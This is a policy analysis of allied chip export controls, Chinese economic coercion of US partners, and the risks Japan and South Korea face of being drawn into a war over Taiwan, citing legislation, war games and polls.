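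In 2019 a Chinese customer was waiting for an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, one of ASML's most advanced. Washington could not block the sale because the machine had too little American content. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by amuse on X, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister instead. The Dutch let the export licence lapse, and ASML never shipped the machine.

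The American controls of October 2022 hit American toolmakers first, while the Netherlands' ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could still sell most of their products. In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reached an unpublished understanding. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and in September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet (EUV). China Focus' *The Alliance Tax* (2026) notes that Japan's minister insisted the rules were not aimed at any country, while the American ambassador in Tokyo celebrated "another win".

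An ally can avoid American jurisdiction by adopting equivalent export controls. In December 2024 Washington applied the foreign direct product rule to many chipmaking machines but exempted those from Japan and the Netherlands. It did not exempt South Korea, which had no comparable controls.

The Netherlands and Japan imposed their 2023 export controls without the agreement of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-member export-control group that works by consensus and includes Russia. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* therefore overstates the legal limits when it argues that Dutch and Japanese law prevents either government from controlling goods outside the arrangement. Both governments still have to justify each extension at home, and EU members run their own licensing, so China can retaliate against the Netherlands alone.

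### The Korean factories in China

South Korea is in a difficult position because its two big memory-chip makers own factories in China. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix pour fresh investment into aging China factories* reports that Samsung makes 40% of its NAND chips, which store data, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes 40% of its DRAM, the working memory of computers, in Wuxi and 30% of its NAND in Dalian. All three plants depend on American etching tools.

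Washington gave Samsung and SK Hynix a one-year exemption in 2022 to keep supplying their Chinese factories with American chipmaking equipment, and an open-ended permission in 2023. It ended that permission in 2025, so the companies now need new licences every year, and each renewal gives Washington an opportunity to ask for something. Wang (2026), in *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan*, reports that the Commerce Department has been holding back approval for American equipment at SK Hynix's Dalian site, and that the delay has also put the company's proposed factory in New York under pressure.

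The restrictions have not yet made the Korean companies leave China. Samsung raised its equity investment in Xi'an by 68% in 2025, and SK Hynix put more than 1 trillion won into its two Chinese sites, because AI data centres had pushed up the price of even older memory chips.

The American rule of November 2026 covered manufacturers as well as data centres. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that chipmakers and packaging firms anywhere now need a licence to deliver certain advanced chips unless the designer has American approval or qualifies automatically. Samsung and TSMC stopped some shipments to Chinese customers while waiting for licences, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Designers based in Israel cannot qualify automatically, although Israel signed both Pax Silica declarations.

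### American penalties and Chinese ones

Chinese companies bought many DUV machines while they could. Their share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, and Chinese factories now have at least 340 of the machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Some of these machines are used to make Huawei's AI chips.

Those purchases are the main reason for the Match Act, which is due to go into the annual defence bill. The version introduced in April, the U.S. Congress's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would give American officials 150 days, extendable once by 90, to certify that every allied supplier had matched the American controls. If an ally had not, Washington would claim jurisdiction over its machines, even those with only a trace of American content. Washington would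 lift these controls once the ally adopted its own, and reimpose them if the ally later weakened them. The ally could therefore choose only whether its own officials or American ones refused the licences to sell to China.

A company that defied the MATCH Act's rules could lose access to American technology, pay fines and have its assets seized, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The bill would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). It would spare existing foreign-owned factories in China, which protects Samsung and SK Hynix more than ASML.

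The Dutch government called the reach of the US bill on exports to China unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that allies should agree on controls rather than impose them on one another. European ministers had also discussed a common response in case the bill passes, and the Dutch prime minister planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December (Mediafax, *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE*).

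China has meanwhile made it riskier for companies to comply with American measures. In April 2026 its government issued two decrees, one on supply-chain security and one on foreign laws that apply beyond their own borders. The second lets Beijing retaliate against foreign companies that carry out such laws, according to the American law firm Debevoise (2026). The legal site Mondaq describes a "malicious entity list" and personal risks for executives and compliance staff. On 2 May the commerce ministry issued its first formal blocking order, which forbids companies to comply with certain American measures. It did so under existing rules, as the Chinese law firm Fangda notes.

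If American law required ASML to stop repairing a Chinese customer's machines, the company could break Chinese rules by complying and would break American ones by continuing. It would probably obey Washington, because China provided 19% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, while an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes light sources that the company needs to build its machines. The Chinese decrees are therefore more likely to make compliance with American controls expensive than to prevent it. The Dutch government has a more evenly balanced choice, because Dutch manufacturers also need Chinese minerals and components.

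### The wedge strategy

Beijing can use a wedge strategy against countries that side with Washington, punishing only the weaker members of the coalition to make the rest hesitate. The political scientist Timothy Crawford, who uses the term more broadly for any attempt to split or weaken a hostile coalition, argued in 2011 that rewards usually work better than threats, because threats tend to push the targets together.

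A few defections can give the remaining allies reason to stop enforcing a control. Suppose, hypothetically, that five allies enforce one, each values Washington's goodwill at 3, and China can impose a loss of 10 on only one enforcing ally, chosen at random. Each ally expects to lose 2, so all five continue to enforce. If two drop out, each of the other three expects to lose 3.3 and has reason to leave as well.

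The seven main cases since 2016 had varied triggers, and only two of them arose from technology controls.

| Target | Trigger | Chinese measure | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2016–17 | Hosting THAAD, an American missile-defence battery | Stopped group tours; closed most of Lotte's supermarkets in China | About $7.5 billion in 2017, by one Korean estimate | Battery stayed; Seoul gave verbal assurances |
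| Australia, 2020 | Call for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 | Tariffs and informal bans on barley, wine, coal and other goods | About A$20 billion of yearly exports affected | No policy change; China lifted the barriers by the end of 2024 |
| Lithuania, 2021 | Letting Taiwan open an office under the name "Taiwanese" | Customs blockage; pressure on firms using Lithuanian parts | Most direct exports to China, about 1% of Lithuania's total | Office kept its name |
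| Buyers of Chinese minerals, from 2023 | Chip controls, later American tariffs | Export licences and bans | $3.4 billion of US output, estimated for a full gallium and germanium ban | Washington suspended a rule in a truce |
| Netherlands, 2025 | Taking control of the chipmaker Nexperia | Ban on exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant | About ¥150 billion for Honda alone | The Hague suspended its order |
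| Hanwha Ocean (South Korea), 2025 | Helping an American inquiry into Chinese shipbuilding | Ban on dealing with five US units | About $60 million, by a Korean lawmaker's estimate | China suspended the ban during the truce |
| Japan, from November 2025 | Prime minister's remarks on Taiwan | Travel warning, seafood ban, ban on military-related exports | About ¥2.2 trillion a year in tourism, by an early forecast | No retraction; export bans remain |

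China often punished companies for their governments' decisions. After Lotte, a South Korean retail group, gave up a golf course for the THAAD site, Chinese inspectors closed its shops for supposed fire-safety faults. In October 2017 Seoul said that it would not add THAAD batteries, join an American missile-defence network or form a military alliance with the United States and Japan. Hanwha, another South Korean company, had bought a shipyard in Philadelphia partly to please Washington. It later became a target because its American units had helped American investigators.

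Beijing usually spared goods it needed. It imposed tariffs that drove Australian wine out of the Chinese market but kept buying Australian iron ore, and high ore prices pushed Australia's total exports to China to a record in 2021. It has not stopped Chinese companies from buying ASML's machines, and it left Korean memory chips largely alone. The countries that enforce the chip controls have some protection as long as China cannot replace what they sell.

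China has responded directly to chip controls by restricting mineral exports. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their rules on DUV machines, it announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, would need licences. In December 2024 it banned sales of both metals to the United States, a day after new American chip controls. In October 2025 it copied the American approach of controlling foreign-made goods, announcing that they would need a Chinese licence if certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Washington and Beijing then agreed a truce in which China suspended that rule for a year and the United States suspended its new "affiliates rule", which had extended export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by firms on its blacklists.

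The affiliates rule had already affected Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple car chips whose Chinese owner, Wingtech, Washington had blacklisted. On 30 September 2025, the day after the rule appeared, the Dutch economy minister took power over the company's main decisions. He said he feared that its chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe, and denied acting for the Americans. However, court papers show that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to gain an exemption, and CSIS attributes his intervention partly to American pressure.

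On 4 October China banned exports from the Guangdong plant that packaged most of Nexperia's chips. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Honda stopped production in Mexico. The United States suspended the affiliates rule on 10 November, and the Dutch suspended their order nine days later, although a Dutch court's removal of the chief executive stood. The Netherlands, a small ally, had taken a risk connected to an American rule that Washington gave up in negotiations within six weeks.

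China's campaign against Japan is still under way. China first warned its citizens against travelling there and effectively banned Japanese seafood. Visitors from mainland China and Hong Kong made up 28% of Japan's tourists in the first eleven months of 2025, according to Fair Observer's *China-Japan Tensions Rise to Highest Levels Since World War II* (2026).

In January 2026 Beijing banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to Japanese military users. In February it cut off 20 organisations, including units of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, and put 20 more under closer scrutiny. Chinese customs recorded no shipments of gallium, dysprosium, terbium or yttrium to Japan in June, according to Hindustan Times' *How Japan PM's Taiwan remarks sparked a year-long rift with China*. By October Tokyo was asking the American government and companies for help because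 Japan's yttrium might run out within months.

China says the ban is meant to stop Japan's "remilitarisation". Global Times' *Rare-earth export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization' nuclear ambitions* says that the yttrium shortage is only a forecast and blames it on Japan's reliance on imports. The same article reports that China supplied 66% of Japan's rare-earth metal imports in 2025. Yttrium is also used in cars and chipmaking, so a halt to shipments hurts industries well beyond defence.

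China treats the United States, Japan's protector, much better than it treats Japan. On 24 November 2026 it extended its suspension of controls on gallium, germanium and antimony for American buyers until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). The restrictions on Japan remain in force. Xi and the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, shook hands at a summit in Shenzhen that month but held no talks. China is combining Crawford's two methods by rewarding the strongest member of the coalition while punishing a weaker one. The United States would have to risk its own supply of minerals to help Japan, so Japan has reason to fear abandonment long before any war.

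### Whether coercion works

Companies give in to Chinese pressure more readily than governments do. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute counted 152 cases of Chinese coercion between 2010 and 2020, and companies apologised in more than four-fifths of the 52 cases against them. In a 2023 study of eight cases against governments, Matthew Reynolds and Matthew Goodman of CSIS found that Beijing had seldom won important policy changes and had often pushed the target closer to Washington.

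The seven cases only partly fit that finding. China gained something from a government in three of them: Seoul's assurances, the Dutch retreat over Nexperia and the American suspension of the affiliates rule. None of these ended an alliance or removed a chip control already in force. China did best against Nexperia and American industry, where it controlled a component that factories could not quickly replace, and worst with Australian barley and coal, which other countries were willing to buy.

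Canada made a larger concession in January 2026, when it agreed to cut its tariff on Chinese electric cars from 100% to 6.1% for a limited number of cars, in return for lower Chinese tariffs on canola. American tariffs on Canadian goods had given it a reason to look for other customers. *The Alliance Tax* links the canola tariffs to Canada's arrest of a Huawei executive, Meng Wanzhou, at Washington's request in December 2018, after which China detained two Canadians for almost three years. But China imposed the canola tariffs mainly in response to the electric car tariff, which Canada had adopted in 2024 after the United States did the same.

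There is also good evidence of a backlash. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of South Koreans with an unfavourable view of China rose from 37% in 2015 to 61% in 2017. Australia joined AUKUS in September 2021, while Chinese trade barriers were in place. China's military build-up would probably have pushed Australia that way anyway, so the barriers may have done more to win public support for the pact than to cause it.

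Any count of concessions misses the governments that avoided a dispute by keeping quiet. Lithuania kept the Taiwanese office in Vilnius, but its president soon called the choice of name a mistake, and few other European governments have followed Lithuania's example. Beijing may have deterred them without changing Lithuania's policy.

### Collective economic defence

China's treatment of Lithuania helped persuade the EU to adopt its anti-coercion instrument, which took effect in December 2023. If a foreign country uses trade or investment to force a policy on the EU or a member, the EU can respond with tariffs, limits on investment or exclusion from public contracts. The Commission has about four months to examine a case, and member governments then have eight to ten weeks to decide by qualified majority whether there was coercion. The Dutch suspended their Nexperia order less than seven weeks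 after China's export ban, much less time than the EU procedure allows.

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument applies to any foreign country, including the United States. Under the Match Act, the Netherlands would have to change its export rules or lose control over them, which looks much like what the EU law defines as coercion. Using the law against Washington would be a drastic step for governments that rely on American protection, though the possibility may help them bargain.

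Others have proposed something closer to a military alliance. In 2022 Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, and Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, called for an "economic Article 5", after the NATO clause that treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. In 2023 Victor Cha, who wrote *Powerplay*, proposed "collective resilience". He calculated that past and present targets of Chinese coercion sell China more than $46 billion a year of goods for which it depends on them for over 70% of its imports. A joint threat to cut off these goods might deter China from coercing any of them. The Star's *As Japan looks to strengthen its defences and security strategy* (2026) reports that Japan's updated security strategy also uses the phrase "collective resilience", but for reducing reliance on China for minerals, energy and food.

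A pledge to retaliate would recreate Snyder's dilemma in economic form. Lithuania would have less reason to be careful if it could count on Australian iron-ore miners to give up their main market in a dispute over the name of Taiwan's office in Vilnius, and Australia could be entrapped in a trade war. Beijing could abuse an exception for victims who had provoked China as easily as Rubin's exception for entrapment. Members would also have to decide whether an ally that enforced an American chip control had acted for the coalition or only for Washington.

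Compensation carries less of this risk, because each member can limit what it pays. Taiwan offered Lithuania a $200 million investment fund and $1 billion in credit, a generous offer for so small an economy. Nobody could cover Japan's losses this way, though allies could share stockpiles of yttrium and other minerals. A shared fund would not lower the average loss in the five-ally example, but China would gain less by targeting the weakest ally.

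On Copeland's theory, collective retaliation could also increase the danger of war if China came to think the loss of trade was permanent. A coalition that threatened to cut off China's imports would need to make clear that it would restore them as soon as China stopped its coercion.

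## Japanese and South Korean fears of being drawn into a Taiwan war

China has been punishing Japan through trade since November 2025 because of its prime minister's answer to a hypothetical question about Taiwan. A war over Taiwan would put far more at risk for Japan and South Korea, which together host nearly 80,000 American troops. Neither country has promised to defend Taiwan, but American aircraft might fly to the fighting from airfields in either country, and China might then attack those airfields.

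### The legal steps into war for Japan

A Japanese cabinet would have to decide whether to let American forces fight from bases in Japan, whether to supply them, and whether to fight alongside them.

The first decision falls under the 1960 security treaty. Article VI lets American forces use bases in Japan for the security of Japan and the Far East. In notes accompanying the treaty, the United States agreed to consult Japan before launching combat operations from Japanese territory, except in response to an attack on Japan under Article V. It also agreed to consult before making major changes to its deployments or weapons there, including bringing in nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower assured the Japanese prime minister that the United States did not intend to act against Japan's wishes, so Tokyo regards consultation as a right to refuse. Japan had no such right during the Taiwan Strait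 crisis of 1954–55. The two governments have never formally used the procedure, and nobody knows how it would work if a missile attack were imminent.

A 2015 security law governs the other two decisions. For decades, Japanese governments had interpreted the country's pacifist constitution as allowing force only against an attack on Japan. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe's cabinet changed that interpretation in July 2014, and parliament passed the law the following year. The law sets out three main situations.

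| Situation | Test | What Japan's Self-Defense Forces may do |
|---|---|---|
| Important influence | Could lead to a direct attack on Japan if left alone | Supply and transport American forces, away from the fighting |
| Survival-threatening | An attack on a close foreign country threatens Japan's survival and puts its people's lives and liberty in clear danger | Use the minimum necessary force, if nothing else would work |
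| Armed attack | An attack on Japan has begun or is clearly about to | Use force once the attack has begun |

Japan's parliament must approve military action, normally in advance. The survival-threatening test is deliberately vague. According to Nippon.com's *Behind the Latest Japan-China Blowup (Part 1)*, the drafters listed factors for a prime minister to weigh, such as the scale of an attack and its distance from Japan, but did not specify which countries counted as close. They had in mind cases such as an attack on an American warship operating with Japanese ones. A Taiwan war would probably meet the test through an attack on American forces, since Japan does not recognise Taiwan as a state.

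These rules could take longer to apply than a crisis would allow. Denzel, who ran a war game for American and Japanese planners in 2022, describes one problem in *Japan’s Most Dangerous Military Constraint Is Time* (2026). American units needed to spread out from their crowded bases before the first missiles arrived, but most participants believed Japan could open private land to them only after an attack. One participant found an earlier option in the same law that the other experts had missed. Denzel advises planners to assume that Tokyo will decide "as cautiously and as late as its politics allow", and to settle the procedures beforehand so that the cabinet still has a choice in a crisis.

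Such preparation could also narrow Japan's choice. If American launchers had already moved onto Japanese farmland, China might treat Japan as a participant whatever the cabinet decided next.

### Why the bases matter and why they are targets

The best-known public evidence on American bases in Japan comes from two sets of war games that Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham ran for CSIS. For *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), they simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. China failed to take the island in most runs, but the United States and Japan lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft, most of the aircraft on the ground. The designers called Japan the linchpin because American fighters could not fight effectively without bases there. China won a deliberately pessimistic version in which Japan stayed neutral.

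In the standard version of the wargame, Japan let American forces use bases on its territory but entered the war only if China attacked that territory. China then had to choose between leaving the bases alone, which would let American aircraft attack its invasion fleet, and bombing them, which would bring Japan into the war. Players on the Chinese side usually bombed them.

In *Target Taiwan* (2025), Lyle Goldstein of Defense Priorities predicts that Tokyo would allow the use of its bases but keep its own forces out. That compromise would be popular in Japan, but the CSIS games suggest that it might end as soon as a Chinese missile hit Okinawa.

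*Lights Out?* (2025) covered 26 war games of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Energy supply was Taiwan's weak point, and the players found it hard to keep the fighting from escalating. A blockade would make Japan's decision harder, since China could impose one without touching Japanese territory. If American escorts sailed from Japanese ports to break the blockade, Tokyo might have to decide whether to support them before anyone had attacked Japan.

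War games can show how useful the bases would be, but not whether a cabinet would allow their use, because the designers chose Japan's policy in advance. Goldstein quotes John Culver, a former American intelligence official, who thought most treaty allies would refuse if asked to help prevent a Chinese conquest of Taiwan.

### Takaichi's answer

On 7 November 2025 Katsuya Okada, an opposition member of parliament, asked Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi which events around Taiwan might count as a survival-threatening situation. She described a scenario in which American forces came to break a blockade and China used force to stop them. She said that China's use of warships and force could be such a situation however one looked at it.

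Takaichi's answer did not change the law, and her cabinet later stated in writing that its position had not changed. She refused to withdraw the remark but said she would avoid discussing specific scenarios in future. Taro Aso had said something similar in 2021, when he was deputy prime minister, but Takaichi was the first sitting prime minister to say it in parliament. Her predecessors had avoided naming a case.

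The political effect was larger. Beijing demanded a retraction and imposed the penalties described in the previous section, so any Japanese leader who softened the position now would seem to be giving in to the pressure. The remark is therefore harder to take back than an ordinary parliamentary answer, and China has more reason to expect Japan to join a war over Taiwan. That expectation may help deter an attack, but it may also make China more likely to plan on hitting Japan at the outset, since there is less to gain by sparing a country that will probably join anyway.

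*Behind the Latest Japan-China Blowup (Part 1)* treats the quarrel as the inevitable result of a gap between Japan's military planning, which has focused on Taiwan for years, and diplomatic language that dates from 1972. The gap explains why the subject would have come up eventually, though a more guarded answer could have delayed it.

### Keen Sword and the revised strategy

About 45,000 Japanese and 12,000 American troops practised defending Japan's south-western islands in the exercise Keen Sword 27, held from 19 to 29 October 2026. The Americans sent an anti-ship missile launcher called NMESIS to Yonaguni, 110 km from Taiwan, for the first time, and put a rocket launcher on nearby Ishigaki (ABC News' *Japan and the US kick off joint drills around islands* (2026)). General Hiroaki Uchikura, the head of Japan's Joint Staff, denied that the exercise was aimed at any country but said its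 near-maximum scale reflected "a heightened sense of crisis" (The Straits Times' *Japan deploys long-range missiles for joint US military drill* (2026)).

Japan used the drill to move its new Type-25 missile, which has a range of about 1,000 km, out of its home base in Kumamoto for the first time. An Associated Press report on ABC News placed the missile on Yonaguni, while an AFP report in The Straits Times placed it at a training ground on the main island of Kyushu. The AFP account is more likely because it was attributed to the Joint Staff. From Kyushu the missile can reach waters near Taiwan, but from Yonaguni it could hit targets deep inside China.

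Under a policy adopted in 2022, Japan may fire long-range missiles once it decides that an enemy has begun an attack, even if nothing has hit Japan yet. The Straits Times' *Japan deploys long-range missile launcher during major drill with US* (2026) reports fears that a misjudgment could lead Japan to strike pre-emptively. Those fears are reasonable in a Taiwan crisis, when Chinese missile units would be on alert whether or not China meant to attack Japan.

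Chinese media presented the exercise as preparation for offence. China Military Online's *US-Japan Keen Sword 27 exercise escalates, raising greater strategic risks* (2026) described a move from defending remote islands to "distributed forward deterrence". An opinion article in Global Times, *US-Japan drills lay bare true meaning of Japan’s ‘exclusive defense’ narrative* (2026), warned that missiles on Yonaguni would put Japan on the front line. Both outlets want Japanese readers to be afraid, but they are right about the geography. The case for the launchers is that small mobile units on many islands are harder to destroy than aircraft parked at a few bases, so China would gain less by striking first.

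Japan was also rewriting its three main security documents, with a target date of 18 December 2026. The draft outline calls for working with the United States to strengthen "denial" (the ability to stop an attack from succeeding) and for greater capacity to sustain a long fight, National Business Daily's *日本推动年内修订“安保三文件”* (2026) reported, citing Chinese state television. Tokyo had also reportedly considered an exception to its rule against letting nuclear weapons into the country. Another Chinese report, Qianlong's *日本拟年内修订“安保三文件”* (2026), said an expert panel was likely to support keeping the rule while recording that some wanted to debate it. An exception would make American nuclear protection more visible and give China another target in Japan.

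### Strategic flexibility in South Korea

The United States keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea, mainly to deter the North. Using them elsewhere is called "strategic flexibility". Washington did so in 2004, when it moved a brigade from Korea to Iraq, and again in 2025, when it temporarily moved Patriot air-defence batteries to the Middle East. Moving troops to a war against China would be more dangerous for Seoul, because China is close and could hit the bases they came from.

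In January 2006 Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, and Ban Ki-moon, the South Korean foreign minister, agreed on a compromise in which Seoul respected the need for strategic flexibility and Washington respected Seoul's position that it would not become involved in a regional conflict in Northeast Asia "against the will of the Korean people". The statement did not specify who would determine that will, or whether American aircraft taking off from Korea would count as Korean involvement. South Korea has no equivalent of Japan's prior-consultation notes, so it would have to rely on this wording.

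The text Seoul and Washington agreed in November 2025 preserves the ambiguity. According to the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025), the two will strengthen American conventional deterrence "against all regional threats to the Alliance", including North Korea, and they "affirm relevant understandings since 2006". Washington can cite the first phrase as covering China, while Seoul can cite the second as preserving its right to stay out. The two countries also stress the importance of peace across the Taiwan Strait and oppose unilateral changes to the status quo, but they do not say what either would do if China attacked Taiwan.

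American officials have since pushed for the wider reading. The Pentagon's January 2026 defence strategy made deterring China a top priority and promised allies "critical but more limited support", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Colby lauds Seoul's greater defense responsibility drive* (2026). Days later Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, visited Seoul, praised South Korea as a "model ally" and called for resilient, dispersed forces in Japan, the Philippines and Korea. In October the American ambassador, Michelle Park Steel, said it was time for Seoul to "stand with" Washington in the Indo-Pacific (Korea JoongAng Daily's *USFK chief calls for year-round training*). General Xavier Brunson, who commands American forces in Korea, wants an Army unit there with cyber, electronic-warfare and space equipment that could detect threats across the region.

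President Lee Jae Myung has accepted part of this programme for his own reasons. He promised to raise defence spending to 3.5% of GDP, and he wants South Korea to take over wartime command of its troops from an American general before his term ends in 2030. In September 2026 the two governments pledged to speed up the transfer (The Korea Times' *Korea, US vow to strengthen cooperation to accelerate wartime OPCON transition* (2026)). Lee presents this as self-reliance and insists that American troops are in South Korea chiefly to deter the North. But if South Korea can hold off the North alone, Washington can more easily send those troops to Taiwan.

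Lee has been cautious about Taiwan. Asked in 2025 whether he would help Taiwan if China attacked, he told *Time* that he would think about it when aliens were about to invade the earth. In November 2026 he warned against excessive diplomatic tension over the island and cited the 1992 agreement that opened relations with Beijing, according to UA.News' *Lee says US alliance is compatible with ties to China*, a summary of a Korea Herald report.

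### A second war in Korea

South Koreans also fear that North Korea would take advantage of a Taiwan war. If the United States moved aircraft, ships and munitions toward Taiwan, Kim Jong Un might see a chance to seize an island or force concessions with nuclear threats. China might also encourage him to make trouble to keep the Americans from concentrating on Taiwan. Markus Garlauskas, a former American intelligence officer, argued in a 2023 Atlantic Council study that Washington had to prepare for war with China and North Korea at once.

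There are good reasons to doubt that Kim would start a full invasion. South Korea has about half a million troops and far better equipment than the North, and the Pentagon judges in its strategy that South Korea can take the main responsibility for deterring the North with limited American help (KBS World's *EEUU destaca el papel de Corea del Sur*). A limited attack is easier to imagine, and it might escalate if each side misread the other.

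The allies have also begun planning for a war that starts in Korea and spreads. Since 2025 their joint exercises have included a team that studies how to keep China and Russia out of a Korean war (The Korea Times' *Allies train for possible Chinese, Russian intervention in Korean Peninsula conflict* (2026)). Brunson said the allies were not having such discussions two years earlier, though a military official noted that previous commanders had publicly raised the possibility of Chinese and Russian intervention.

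Unlike Tokyo, Seoul can cite the fear of a second war and tell Washington that keeping South Korean forces in Korea is a contribution, because it prevents another front from opening. American officials may not take this argument at face value, since it also suits a government that wants to avoid a war with China.

### What the public would accept

Polls give very different impressions of Japanese opinion depending on the question.

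| Pollster and date | Question, in summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asahi, spring 2023 | What should the Self-Defense Forces do if the United States and China fight over Taiwan? | 56% rear support only; 27% no cooperation with US forces; 11% fight alongside them |
| Kyodo, 15–16 November 2025 | Should Japan exercise collective self-defence in a Taiwan contingency? | 48.8% in favour; 44.2% against |
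| Yomiuri, 21–23 November 2025 | Is Takaichi's stance towards China appropriate? | 56% yes; 29% no |
| Mainichi, 22–23 November 2025 | Was her remark about Taiwan a problem? | 50% no; 25% yes |

The Mainichi and Yomiuri polls measured support for a prime minister under foreign pressure, not willingness to fight. Only Asahi offered a middle option, and more than half of its respondents chose it. Opinion may have shifted in the two and a half years between Asahi's 11% and Kyodo's 48.8%, but much of the gap probably arises because Kyodo offered only two answers. "Collective self-defence" is also a legal term, and a respondent could support it while imagining Japanese ships escorting tankers. A government that relied on the Kyodo figure could lose public support once casualties began.

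A South Korean poll from the early 2020s also included a middle option. About 42% of respondents preferred rear-area support for American forces in a Taiwan conflict, about 22% wanted to take part in joint military operations, and fewer than one in five wanted no role. So most people in both countries seem willing to help the Americans from a distance. But China might still attack a country that provided only rear-area support, and neither poll included a question about missile strikes on the respondents' own country.

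### When both fears rise together

In RAND's *Like-Minded Allies?* (2023), Hornung, Priebe and colleagues asked policymakers and experts in Japan, South Korea and the Philippines how they would react if Washington changed its support for Taiwan. Japanese interviewees favoured more high-level visits, arms sales and American forces near the island because they thought these would deter China. South Korean and Filipino interviewees cared more about stability in the strait than about Taiwan's status. They feared that highly publicised American support would provoke Beijing without deterring it, though the South Koreans supported more arms sales.

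All three groups opposed a reduction in American support for Taiwan. They would see it as a sign that Washington was less committed to defending their own countries, even though those countries have defense treaties with the United States and Taiwan does not.

Hornung and colleagues kept the officials and experts they interviewed anonymous to encourage frankness, and finished the research in February 2023. The interviewees gave their views in peacetime, and a crisis might change them. They expected Tokyo and Seoul to respond to doubts about American reliability by first trying to pull the United States closer. If they are right, fear of abandonment leads an ally to accept more risk of entrapment.

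Japan's risks of abandonment and entrapment can both rise, as an invented example shows. Suppose either outcome would mean a loss of 100. While Washington seems reliable, a moderate commitment carries a 10% risk of abandonment and a 4% risk of entrapment, for an expected loss of 14. A firmer commitment carries risks of 7% and 10%, for an expected loss of 17, so Japan stays moderate. If Washington then starts to look unreliable, the risk of abandonment rises to 30% under the moderate commitment and 20% under the firmer one, while the risks of entrapment stay the same. The expected losses are now 34 and 30, so Japan chooses the firmer commitment. Its risk of abandonment has risen from 10% to 20%, and its risk of entrapment from 4% to 10%.

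As with the chip controls, this is worthwhile only if firmness makes Washington more loyal, and the evidence for that is mixed. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Colby had pressed Japan and Australia to say what they would do in a war over Taiwan, although Washington would not say what it would do. Four months later, after Takaichi had said more than any predecessor about how Japan might respond, President Trump called her soon after speaking to Xi. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that he advised her not to provoke Beijing over Taiwan, though Tokyo partly disputed this account.

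South Korea experienced both fears in August 2026, when Trump ordered cuts to the summer exercise with South Korean forces. He said he wanted to encourage talks with North Korea, and Lee said he respected the decision (The Korea Times' *Lee says respects Trump's decision to promote dialogue with NK* (2026)). Some observers thought Trump was also punishing Seoul for its reluctance to help in the war with Iran. Because of that war, the US Marine Corps had already warned that it would have few forces for a September landing drill in Korea, which was then cancelled (Zhao 2026, *US’ cancellation of marine drills with South Korea*). If the observers were right, South Korea lost some protection against North Korea by staying out of the Iran war.

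Allies can respond to such doubts in other ways. When the United States reduced its forces abroad in the 1960s and 1970s, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and West Germany raised defence spending, worked more with their neighbours and stayed aligned with Washington, according to RAND's *Balancing Act*. South Korea also started a nuclear weapons programme, which it gave up under American pressure. University of Maryland researchers see a similar mixture today, as Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines strengthen their ties to the United States while developing alternatives to it.

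Australia and the Philippines face the same two fears from different positions. Australia is far from Taiwan and has fought beside the United States in nearly every major war of the past century, so it has more freedom to choose. In 2025 an Australian minister, Pat Conroy, responded to Colby's reported demand by saying that Australia would not commit troops in advance. Australian experts surveyed by CSIS thought the United States was less ready to take risks for Taiwan than for its treaty allies, which CSIS suggested might reflect worry about entrapment. The Philippines has less choice because its northern islands lie close to Taiwan and it has opened bases in northern Luzon to American forces. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said in August 2025 that his country could not stay out of a war over Taiwan, given its location and the many Filipinos who work there. Goldstein thinks Manila could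 offer useful sites but little fighting strength, and a country in that position can become a target with little influence over the war.

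## When sharing intelligence and AI targeting data makes an ally a party to war

An ally can help an American strike without sending troops or opening an airfield. A radar on a Japanese island or a satellite station in Australia might find the Chinese ship that an American missile then sinks. International law governs when such help makes the ally a party to the war, but China could attack the ally regardless of its legal status.

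### Three legal questions

Milanovic (2023), in *The International Law of Intelligence Sharing During Military Operations*, separates three questions about a state that shares intelligence with one side in a war: whether it breaks a rule such as neutrality, whether it becomes complicit in its partner's wrongdoing, and whether it becomes a party to the conflict. A state can do any of these without doing the others.

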